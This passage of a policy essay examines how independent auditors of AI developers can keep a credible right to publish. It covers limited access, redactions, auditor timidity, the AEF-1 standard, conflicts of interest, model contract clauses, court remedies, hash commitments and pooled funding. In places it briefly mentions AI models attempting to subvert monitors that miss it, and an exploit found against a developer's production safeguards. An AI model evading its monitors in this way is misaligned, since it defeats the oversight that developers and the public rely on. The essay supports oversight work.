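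The fired researchers made the same complaint. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back. Mikita Balesni recalled watching auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why they had to, given Altman's public commitment. All three researchers have reason to resent OpenAI, but they also saw from inside the company how it dealt with auditors.

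OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The lack of standards is real and helps explain why each assessor has different terms. It's a weaker excuse for offering so much less than Altman had promised, because the evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic had already shown in October that a developer could give METR something close to an employee's access.

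Nathan Calvin, who also criticized METR's narrow scope, still thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the September commitment had "not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, because even well-meaning developers have intellectual property to hide. In his new essay, Amodei nevertheless proposed embedded evaluators with employee-like access as a principle for legislation.

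### How limited access can empty a right to publish

An auditor can publish only what it finds. For example, a developer might have ten serious safety problems. One auditor is allowed to publish everything it finds, but its scope covers five of the problems and it can see the records for only three of those. Another has an employee's access and finds eight, but the developer redacts four. The public learns about three problems from the first auditor and four from the second, even though only the first had an unlimited right to publish. The second can also tell readers that it had to leave something out.

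The first auditor's readers may see no sign that anything is missing. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, which helps with gaps it knows about, but it can't list a problem that nobody mentioned and its data don't show. As in the hospital example, an auditor can publish everything it finds and still leave its readers no better off.

The kind of data an auditor receives matters as much as the amount. For the first stage of its work, Apollo will receive data on behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. An auditor that saw only flagged behaviour could honestly report that it had found no attempts at subversion, even if the monitors had missed every one. The exploit that METR and Redwood found that summer shows how this could happen, although OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. Apollo will also have access to the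 monitoring systems and the means to run its own tests, which should catch some of what the monitors miss.

METR's assessment is better protected against this problem. METR can sample records of what the model did during training, and is looking specifically for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. If one record in a thousand contained a certain kind of misbehaviour, METR would have to examine about 3,000 random records to have a 95% chance of seeing it. For now, METR can sample records only from OpenAI's largest training run. If the misbehaviour occurred only in a smaller run, or among the agents that OpenAI's staff use every day, METR would have nothing to publish about it.

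## How can auditors bind themselves?

Even with an unrestricted right to publish, an auditor that wants early access to the next model can tone down a finding before the developer sees the draft. There is then no redaction to disclose. METR's omissions in the four-company pilot were a mild version of this.

A timid auditor can harm readers as much as a meddling developer can. If the auditor called 40% of unsafe models safe, the hospital in the earlier example would ignore its favourable reports, just as it would if the developer had interfered that often.

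An auditor needn't be corrupt to soften a report. It may sincerely believe that the public benefits more from its next audit than from one blunt passage. Suppose a blunt report would lower its chance of testing the next model from 90% to 60%. If it values that audit at 10 and a blunt report today at 2, being blunt loses it 3 on average and gains it 2, so it softens. If softening also had a 50% chance of being discovered, and the auditor would lose 4 if it were, softening would carry an average loss of 2 and the blunt report would be the better choice. An auditor can therefore bind itself by making softening easier to detect, or by arranging to lose less when a report annoys a developer.

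### What AEF-1 asks for

The main shared standard is AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. It includes a checklist covering evaluation conditions and the evaluator's conflicts of interest.

The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes these rules to criticise them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as requiring that the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

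The biology evaluator SecureBio says it meets the transparency conditions by disclosing which tests it ran, the settings it used, which versions of the model it had, and for how long. It also tells readers whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions, and it does not let developers redact a result because it is unfavourable.

The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter names Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters of AEF-1. People from all three also helped write the standard, which makes their adopting it less surprising. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes AEF-1 as voluntary. The letter calls for such conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced", but mentions no penalty for an adopter that falls short. For now, the only consequence is how readers judge the adopter's answers on the form.

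### Four days with Astra

SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra model shows how the form can reveal limits on an audit. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before the public release, and that it had received four. It also noted that, under AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had reduced the scope of its assessment.

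Readers need this information to judge how much confidence a clean result justifies. Suppose, using invented rates, that a 20-day test would catch a serious problem 80% of the time and a four-day test would catch it 30% of the time. The hospital starts out 60% confident that the model is safe. A clean report raises that to 88% after the 20-day test but only to 68% after the four-day test, and the hospital would buy the model only in the first case. Without the form, it couldn't tell how long the test had lasted.

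But the form didn't get SecureBio its fifth day, let alone the other fifteen. SecureBio could publish the shortfall only afterward, and OpenAI had little to fear from the disclosure. The missing day may have had an innocent cause, such as a late version of the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer is less likely to restrict access during it, but SecureBio had an agreement about time and still got less than agreed.

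It's also hard to say whether SecureBio broke the standard. Its statement that 20 days are "often" needed is a benchmark, not a minimum, and an adopter can publish a form listing many shortfalls and remain an adopter. SecureBio's experience is also fairly ordinary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

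### Refusing work below stated terms

An auditor could instead strengthen its bargaining position by announcing that it will turn down any audit that offers less than a certain amount of time, access or freedom to publish. Suppose a respected auditor's report is worth 10 to a developer, and each working day of early access reduces that benefit by 0.5. If the developer knows that the auditor would rather have four days than none, it offers four and gains 8. If the auditor has publicly ruled out anything under 15 days, and the developer believes it, the developer grants 15 days and gains 2.5, which is better than having no report. If the auditor demanded 25 days, the developer would refuse because it would lose 2.5.

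The announcement is believable only if the auditor would lose something by backing down. The disclosure form helps because an auditor that promised to refuse an offer of four days and then accepted it would have to publish the number.

SecureBio has reserved a narrow right to modify or refuse an evaluation if there is too little protection against harmful use of its testing. If its access to the model is too limited, it promises only to say so in its public report.

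Auditors have good reason to be cautious about refusing short audits, because four days of testing might catch a dangerous capability that nobody else would have looked for, and the public gains nothing from a refusal on principle if the launch goes ahead anyway. As a compromise, an auditor could accept the short audit, publish the individual results, and refuse to give any overall conclusion about risk. The public would still get the warnings without the developer getting the reassuring sentence it wanted for its system card. An auditor could adopt this rule without a developer's agreement, as long as its contracts left it free to publish.

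Auditors' refusals also need to be visible, and at present they mostly aren't. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and covers METR's relationships with AI companies as well as the companies' secrets, so outsiders probably wouldn't hear if METR turned a developer down. Publishing a yearly count of refusals would reveal much less than announcing each one. For example, an auditor might report that it had declined three of eleven offers because the terms were too weak, though with so few developers, some readers would guess which ones it had turned down.

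### Deciding in advance what counts as serious

An auditor can usually soften a finding by choosing a milder adjective. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model gave experts "meaningful" help on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, although it still needed human input because its judgement was limited. With the outer layer of safeguards removed, the model occasionally gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. Nothing suggests that SecureBio toned down these findings, but a reader can't tell how much more help the model would have had to give for SecureBio to call it "severe".

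An auditor can define its severity ratings before testing. For example, it might write that it will call the model's help "severe" if testers using the model complete at least half of the tasks they fail without it, and give someone else a dated copy of that rule. If the testers then complete 55% of those tasks and the auditor calls the help "moderate", whoever holds the copy can see that the auditor broke its rule.

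A timid auditor could set a lenient threshold for the same reason it would soften a report. This is less of a worry because the auditor doesn't yet know which findings a lenient threshold would let pass, and other experts can object before there is a result to defend. An auditor can also publish the threshold without publishing the test. SecureBio keeps one set of tasks entirely to itself and withholds the answers to its other private tasks from developers, so a company could know the pass mark without being able to train its model on the questions.

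Some judgements can't be reduced to a threshold. SecureBio's staff assessed GPT-5.6 Sol partly through expert conversations with it about biology, and a numerical threshold set in advance might have missed what the experts noticed. For this kind of work, the auditor could at least promise to publish each expert's rating separately, which would make it harder for an editor to hide the most concerned expert's rating in an average.

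### Conflicts of interest

On AEF-1's checklist, auditors state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that they can truthfully answer no even if an evaluator left the developer last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is considering a job offer from it. His clearest example is the METR researcher who received a job offer from Anthropic while assessing the company. METR disclosed the offer in its report but still answered "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman also says that the four-company report credited a METR researcher who had recently worked at OpenAI, and that its checklist didn't mention that job.

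Scientific journals generally also ask about past interests. *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within 48 months before submission. The usual defence of looser rules for AI auditors is that the field is tiny. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British systems-assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is a good argument against banning former employees from audits, but not against asking them to disclose where they used to work, which would add one line to the form.

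AEF-1 forbids control of an assessor by the developer under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman objects that he finds no express ban on control by the developer's rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's stake would also tend to make a report harsher, which would confuse readers as much as timidity would.

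METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the reports they affect. Its disclosures are unusually personal. NPR quotes one in which METR said that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees. Readers can't tell from this whether the relationships biased the report, since friendship might make an evaluator more lenient or just better informed. Rules that remove conflicts, such as METR's new rule on job offers, are more useful than disclosure requirements.

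### What METR will sign

METR publishes principles for its engagements under the title "our approach to working with AI companies". It is strictest about money. It refuses funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by their employees or at their direction.

METR has been much more flexible about publication. It accepted OpenAI's approval right twice, and Anthropic's broad redaction right in the study that ended in October. METR attributed its right to disclose Anthropic's redactions to its "transparency approach", according to the translation by uncutnews.ch. Like SecureBio with its four days, METR also reported missing a standard it had named, telling readers that the report did not achieve "transparency about the evidence".

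METR seems to accept tight restrictions as long as it can describe them, but it hasn't always insisted on that condition. In the test of OpenAI's monitoring last summer, the two researchers had no independent right to disclose redactions. A developer negotiating with METR can see from this record that METR has usually preferred restricted access to no access.

Refusing payment helps less than it might, because METR still relies on access and free tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR has written that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship" with them. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it might be able to pay for more of its own tokens on public models, but it would still need the companies to give it access to unreleased ones.

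Adan and colleagues draw the same distinction. They treat a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls for the funded period, but a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, since the company can withdraw them. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing power, funding and model access never had more than partial independence. This finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run adversarial tests without risking one's access. The definition is sensible, though, and under it METR is also only partly independent.

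Auditors that turn down company money also depend more on donors. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR's ban covers employees' donations, but its public summary doesn't mention investors. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropy too unpredictable to support the field and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

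SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment, discloses whether it was paid, and never accepts money that depends on the results. A fixed fee probably adds little to the pressure an auditor already feels over access. METR's refusal of payment has the advantage that outsiders can understand it immediately and don't have to trust that a payment had no conditions.

### Guidance on what a report should contain

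Several other documents set out what evaluators or developers should report. STREAM, a standard that METR staff helped write, covers what companies should share to show that their evaluations were rigorous, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). *Audit Cards* (2025) offers auditors a checklist that it calls a flexible guide, with questions about which parts of a system the developer put off limits. OpenAI released its playbook in May 2026, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, released its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) in July.

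| Guidance | Who would follow it | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers | Evidence that evaluations were rigorous, so far for chemical and biological weapons |
| *Audit Cards* | Auditors | Scope, access, exclusions and conflicts of interest |
| AEF-1 | Auditors | Independence, access and transparency |
| OpenAI's playbook | Outside evaluators | Sound tests of capabilities and safeguards |
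| The network's document | Outside evaluators | Good practice in automated evaluations |

STREAM, the playbook and the network's document mostly cover how to measure well and document the work, so an auditor could follow all their advice on measurement and still have its report blocked. AEF-1 covers who controls the report, which doesn't ensure that the test is good. METR's work on GPT-5.4 shows how these documents complement each other. The playbook uses it to explain why evaluators should check for shortcuts. STREAM's approach, if extended beyond weapons, would call for OpenAI to give enough detail in its own system card for readers to judge METR's corrected estimate. Under AEF-1, METR would decide how to present that estimate.

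Good measurement rules can also make timid auditors easier to spot. UK AISI expects shared practices to make evaluations more comparable. If two auditors test the same model by the same method and one keeps finding less, readers have a reason to ask why. Because OpenAI published the playbook, an auditor that follows it can better defend an awkward result when OpenAI objects.

### A more compliant auditor

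Even if an auditor commits to reporting rules, a developer can hire a different one, as bond issuers do with rating agencies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms.

The auditor that insists on 15 days leaves the developer a gain of 2.5. A rival offers to do the audit in four days, at a cost to the developer of 2. If readers trust the rival's report less, so that it is worth only 6 to the developer, the developer still gains 4 and switches. The developer stays with the stricter auditor only if the rival's report is worth less than 4.5. A strict auditor can therefore lose a client even when everyone knows that the rival's audit is worse.

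A shared standard can change this calculation if every auditor whose report is worth having refuses to accept less than 15 days. The developer then has no reason to switch, because a rival would require the same minimum. This is conceivable in a field that has a few dozen organisations worldwide, by one estimate NPR quotes, and easier in specialities such as biological weapons, where only a handful of teams can do the work. But AEF-1 sets no such minimum, so its adopters can still compete by accepting short deadlines, even if they all disclose them.

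Alternatively, readers could give less weight to any report that falls below the standard. Then not every auditor would have to join, because a four-day audit would be worth little to the developer whoever carried it out. The disclosure form is enough for this if readers check it and don't assume that auditors who publish no form met the standard.

Whether a developer benefits from a pliable auditor depends largely on what it wants from the audit. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists three uses for outside assessments: confirming safety claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the company's expertise. A developer that mainly wants confirmation may find a pliable auditor ideal, but one that needs a virologist to find out what its model can do gains nothing from a pliable auditor without that expertise.

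The voluntary commitments that six companies signed at the White House in September could increase demand for confirmation. The companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", and a developer that only has to show it hired one gets nearly the full benefit from the cheapest auditor. Accenture is in the market despite its commercial ties to Anthropic. An insurer that gave no credit for audits shorter than 15 days would probably protect stricter auditors more than another signature on AEF-1 would.

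## Which contract terms and other devices can make the promise hold?

A developer with the right to approve an audit report can block it even if the auditor refuses to soften its findings, so the contract has to bind the developer too. The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December will soon be signing contracts with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies will also aim to have a board committee review their compliance with the accord by January 31. Neither milestone gives the auditor a right to publish, so each auditor and company will have to negotiate one.

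### A model agreement

A useful contract deals separately with each way of escaping the reporting rule. The time limits in this model are only illustrations.

| Clause | Departure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Both sides announce the audit within three days of signing, with its subject, its depth and a final reporting date | Leaving silently, or reporting only good results |
| The auditor sends the developer a draft and may publish 21 days later, whether or not the developer has replied | Blocking or stalling the report |
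| The developer may remove only information on a closed list, and never the main conclusions | Removing evidence because it looks bad |
| A referee chosen at signing settles disputed redactions within seven days | Stretching the closed list |
| The auditor may disclose what kind of information is missing, whether it mattered, and who ended the audit if it stopped early | Hiding interference or withdrawal |
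| The auditor keeps its access to the next two major models, whatever it finds | Punishing a harsh report |
| The auditor sends a regulator the full draft on the day the developer gets it | Pressing the auditor to rewrite the draft unseen |

The announcement has to come at signing. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes a "minimalist" option in which a company only acknowledges that a review took place, so a company that waits for the results can skip the acknowledgement when they are bad. To keep an unreleased model secret, the announcement can describe the subject as the company's next major release. It should also give the depth of the audit. Brundage and colleagues offer a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even against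 deception. The final reporting date shouldn't depend on the launch, because a developer could then delay the report by calling the release a preview.

An approval clause lets a developer stop a report by never answering, while the 21-day clause lets the auditor publish unless the developer objects in time and on a permitted ground. On October 14, METR proposed that developers allow timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters. In a contract, a number of days is safer than a word like "timely", because the two sides can argue about what "timely" means just as a launch approaches.

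The closed list is hard to write because an exception for trade secrets would cover most of what an auditor sees inside an AI company. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework from June, proposed that developers could redact their own public documents to protect trade secrets, public safety, model security and national security, or to comply with the law. Under US federal law, trade secrets include almost any information that has economic value because others don't know it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A person familiar with the labs' past dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both crucial intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes.

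The contract should therefore name the kinds of information that may be redacted, such as model architecture, customers' identities, and the prompts that defeated a safeguard. Anthropic's framework also has a good test for excessive redaction. Readers of a developer's public risk report should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach about the same conclusion about the level of risk as they would with all the developer's information. An audit contract could apply the same test to the auditor's report. If the redactions fail it, the developer would have to offer a substitute, such as a range in place of an exact figure, or let the auditor tell readers that the report fails. METR's November report on Anthropic's research speed would probably have failed, since METR thought readers had to rely too much on its judgement.

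None of the AI agreements described earlier provides for a referee in its published terms. The job might suit a retired judge with a technical adviser, who would read the disputed passages at the developer's office. To discourage extreme demands, each side could propose a wording and the referee would have to choose one of the two, as arbitrators do in American baseball salary disputes. Suppose the auditor wants to publish that a monitor missed 34% of test attacks. A developer that demands deletion of the whole sentence will probably lose, but it has a better chance if it proposes replacing the figure with "between a quarter and a half".

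If the referee misses the deadline, the auditor should publish the report without the disputed passage, because a secret can't be withdrawn once it is published. If the auditor later wins the dispute, it should restore the passage. A developer could exploit this rule by disputing everything, so whoever loses a dispute should pay for it.

The right to disclose a withdrawal has to survive the end of the contract. Otherwise a developer could end the auditor's right to publish by terminating the audit. The two sides should also agree on the wording of the disclosure at signing, for example "The developer ended this audit after 12 of 30 planned days", because a developer won't want to negotiate it after ending the audit.

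Continued access matters a great deal to auditors. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan described what she hears from evaluators: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back ...". A ban on retaliation would do little for them, because a developer can always give another reason for choosing someone else. A guarantee of access to the next two models works better because nobody has to prove a motive. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) propose something similar for a national oversight body, pairing multiyear funding with access, including to models a company uses only internally, so that companies can't quietly withdraw either one.

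In the earlier example, a blunt report was worth less to the auditor than the access it would lose by writing one. If the developer guarantees future audits, the auditor doesn't face that loss until the last guaranteed audit. The two sides can keep postponing the last audit by renewing the guarantee before each set of tests begins, when nobody knows the results yet. Or they can agree on a fixed term with no renewal. A gentle report then can't win the auditor more work from that developer, although it may still win work from others.

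The copy for the regulator is useful only if people trust it. The obvious recipient in the United States is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer might worry about political use of its secrets, and if the centre stayed quiet about a bad report, readers might wonder why. A second copy could go to another country's institute. The contract should explicitly permit these copies. US trade-secret law protects individuals who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government, but a model can be dangerous without violating any law.

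### Going to court

A developer whose auditor leaks a secret can ask a court for damages and an injunction, an order to stop. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, damages can cover the developer's loss and the auditor's gains, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the leak was wilful and malicious. The risk of leaks is real. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach banking data held by Capital One. Homewood and colleagues suggest keeping a log of the files that reviewers read. The log would also protect the auditor, who could use it to show that they had never opened the leaked file.

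An auditor that can't publish can claim much less in damages. A nonprofit that charged no fee has lost no money, so a court might award it only a token sum. The harm falls on customers who bought the model without reading the report, and they didn't sign the contract.

An auditor that has granted an approval right takes a risk if it publishes without approval, even if its report contains no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he had published without the agency's approval. The government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book revealed no classified information. The decision relied on the officer's position of trust, so an AI auditor might do better in court, but few auditors would want to take that risk.

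The contract can fix the damages in advance. California law presumes that an agreed sum in a business contract is valid unless the party resisting payment shows that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all based in the state. But in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the state's Supreme Court required a reasonable relationship between the sum and the harm the parties could have anticipated. An auditor could easily justify a sum that covers the wasted wages of six people over eight weeks, perhaps $240,000. If hiding a finding is worth $50 million to the developer, damages of $240,000 won't deter it, and a court might refuse to enforce a sum close to $50 million.

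English law is more flexible. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge on a motorist who overstayed in a free car park, although the operator had lost no money directly. The court asked whether the charge was out of all proportion to the operator's legitimate interest in having drivers obey the time limit. An auditor has a legitimate interest in publishing its findings, so it could ask for a larger sum under English law than its wasted wages would justify in California.

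The payment shouldn't go to the auditor, because the auditor might then gain more from a blocked report than from a published one. A common fund for audits would be a better recipient, though a California judge might be less willing to treat a payment to the fund as compensation.

When money is a poor remedy, a court can order a party to do what it promised, which lawyers call specific performance. An auditor has a good argument for such an order because its loss is hard to measure. But judges dislike orders they would have to keep supervising. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to force a company to keep a loss-making supermarket open, although its lease required it to. A judge would probably be just as reluctant to order a developer's staff to help six auditors for four months. An order not to interfere with a finished report is much simpler.

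Under the 21-day clause, the auditor publishes when the period ends without needing an order, and the developer has to persuade a judge to stop it. This is a big advantage for an auditor that can't afford a long lawsuit. Arbitration usually takes place in private, so a contract that sends disputes to arbitration should let the auditor announce that there is a dispute.

Outsiders could sometimes enforce the contract too. California lets a third person enforce a contract that two parties made expressly for that person's benefit. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that benefiting the third person must have been a motivating purpose of the contract, so customers couldn't enforce an audit contract merely because they would find the audit useful. England's Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 lets the parties give enforcement rights to a named person or a class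 of people, such as every hospital that buys the model.

These rights are valuable because the auditor and the developer might both prefer to drop the reporting rule once they see the results, and a contract between only the two of them can't stop them from agreeing to change it. California's statute protects the outsider only until the parties cancel the contract. Under the English act, once the outsider has told the parties that it accepts the term, they generally can't cancel or alter its right without its consent, unless the contract provides otherwise. No developer would willingly expose itself to lawsuits from millions of users, but it might let one named outsider, such as its insurer, sue for publication and not for damages.

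### When reputation does the work

A developer may keep its promise without any threat of a lawsuit if readers would stop trusting it after a breach. Suppose it gains g by suppressing a finding now. If the public finds out, it loses trust worth v in every later period. It gives each period a weight δ (the Greek letter delta) compared with the one before, so the trust it loses is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to vδ/(1 − δ). With a chance d of exposure, suppression doesn't pay if

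g ≤ d × v × δ/(1 − δ).

With g = 10, v = 2 and δ = 0.9, future trust is worth 18, so the promise holds only if the chance of exposure is at least 10/18, or about 56%. This minimum is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 56% |
| The developer is more patient (δ = 0.95) | 38 | 26% |
| The developer is less patient (δ = 0.8) | 8 | Even certainty isn't enough |
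| Suppression gains it twice as much (g = 20) | 18 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Exposure comes five periods later | 10.6 | 94% |
| Readers forgive it after three periods | 4.9 | Even certainty isn't enough |
| Exposure also triggers a payment worth 10 | 28 | 36% |

Credit ratings seem to have gone wrong because penalties were delayed. Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that the agencies had no reason to be strict before 2008, because penalties for bad ratings would take around a decade to arrive and wouldn't threaten their survival, while a strict agency would lose business immediately. Reputation can still be decisive, as when Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after the collapse of Enron, whose accounts it had audited. But Scholl also notes that governments have since avoided putting large accounting firms out of business, because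 so few are left. Frontier AI has the same problem. A customer that no longer trusts a developer may have only two or three others to choose from, so it may keep buying, and v may be small.

Contract terms can strengthen the effect of reputation, without anyone going to court, by making a suppressed finding more likely to be exposed. In the starting example, a 30% chance of exposure makes the expected loss only 5.4, and the developer suppresses the finding. If a redaction statement and a regulator's copy raise the chance to 60%, the expected loss rises to 10.8, and the developer publishes.

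People also have to be able to recognise a breach. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that when OpenAI announced its four agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Sam Altman's pledge of employee-like access. Mowshowitz thought it plausible that the agreements satisfied the accord. A company that has made a strong promise and a weak one can point to whichever it has kept, and readers who don't remember the exact words won't think less of it.

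### What a published hash proves

A cryptographic hash helps when a document has to stay secret for now but readers need to know that nobody has changed it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code, which is 64 characters long with the widely used SHA-256. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

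Suppose an auditor finishes its test plan in March. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and publishes only the hash. In June it publishes the plan and the random number. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches the one from March, the plan has not changed. Without the random number, readers could guess a short secret text. If it were just "pass" or "fail", they could hash both words and see which one matched.

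AI companies have recently made discoveries about cryptographic security, which the White House says "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to CNA. As a precaution, an auditor could publish hashes from two unrelated hash functions, so that a flaw in one wouldn't undo the commitment.

An auditor can hash a false report, or one that omits a finding, as easily as an honest one, so a matching hash doesn't prove that the text is true or complete. The auditor could also run the tests first and write the "plan" around the results, or publish hashes of ten plans with different pass marks and later reveal only the most convenient one. A public log with one numbered entry per audit would prevent the auditor from choosing among several plans, and the developer's access records could show whether testing started before the plan was final.

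A redacted report no longer matches the hash of the full one. The auditor can solve this by hashing each paragraph separately, together with its own random number. If the auditor publishes 34 of 40 paragraphs, readers can check those 34 and see where the other six belong. When the reasons for secrecy expire, the auditor can publish the other six so that readers can check them too.

The best time to hash a report is just before the developer sees the draft. OpenAI's comments on METR's Hugging Face investigation led to changes in emphasis and tone that readers couldn't see. If METR had published a hash of the draft before sending it to OpenAI, and had given the draft to a regulator, the regulator could have confirmed that the draft was the original and compared it with the final version.

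The auditor can still refuse to reveal the document behind its hash. Escrow solves this by giving the document to a third party, such as a law firm, with instructions to publish it on a set date unless the referee has ruled against a passage. The developer and auditor then can't stop publication by doing nothing. But someone who holds unredacted reports from several developers would be an attractive target. Nguyen and colleagues expect that a body with early access to every leading lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The escrow agent should therefore hold only a version that is safe to publish. If the full text has to be in escrow, the auditor can encrypt it and split the key among three parties, so that it takes any two of them to open it.

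### Who pays and who chooses

A developer that chooses its own auditor can still look for one that won't use these clauses. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the mistakes of the bond-rating business, and that companies and governments should pool the money for evaluators. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the company as saying that long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

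Under a 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which came to roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

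Who chooses the auditor matters more than whether the developer pays the auditor directly. If a common fund paid whichever auditor the developer picked, auditors would still have to please developers to get work.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would phase in private verifiers and give developers a role in choosing them. Government examiners would do all the verification at first, because ARI thinks there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet. In the next phase, the developer would add a licensed verifier of its own choosing for each type of risk. Finally, if the market matures, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. All fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator. Verifiers would rotate, and staff would face restrictions on moving between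 verifiers and developers.

Using two verifiers, one chosen by the developer and one assigned, makes softening easier to detect, because any marked difference between their assessments would lead to a review. In the reputation example, a 60% chance that the assigned verifier would independently find the problem the developer's verifier left out would be enough on its own to deter suppression. A second verifier doubles the cost and requires more specialists, who are scarce.

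ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that comes from any one developer. The cap can't be very low while there are so few developers. A verifier that works for only four developers must get at least 25% of its revenue from one of them, so a 20% cap would force it to find other business. ARI accepts this and would set the cap according to the size of the market.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), co-written by Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would fund it. Voluntary participation makes the plan easier to start but weaker as a commitment, because a developer that fears its next auditor may not take part. The clearinghouse would need to publish its list of members so that readers could see when one left.

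In its June framework, Anthropic suggested that government agencies could rate auditors on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and randomly assign the highly rated ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Random assignment would make it pointless for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. But an auditor's public reasoning depends partly on what the developer lets it publish. An auditor could get a poor rating because it was assigned to a secretive developer, unless the agency also read the unredacted report.

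Developers may also cooperate less with an auditor they didn't choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that when companies commission assessments only to satisfy a legal requirement, assessors can find it harder to win support for deeper changes. An assigned auditor would face a similar problem, and pooled funding won't secure its access to the developer. Anthropic's framework has a stronger remedy. An agency could act if an evaluator hadn't had enough time or access, and in some cases could stop the developer from deploying further models until it provided them.

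The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR can't do much about that suspicion by itself. If a third party had assigned METR to Anthropic, critics could at least not object that Anthropic had picked a friendly auditor.

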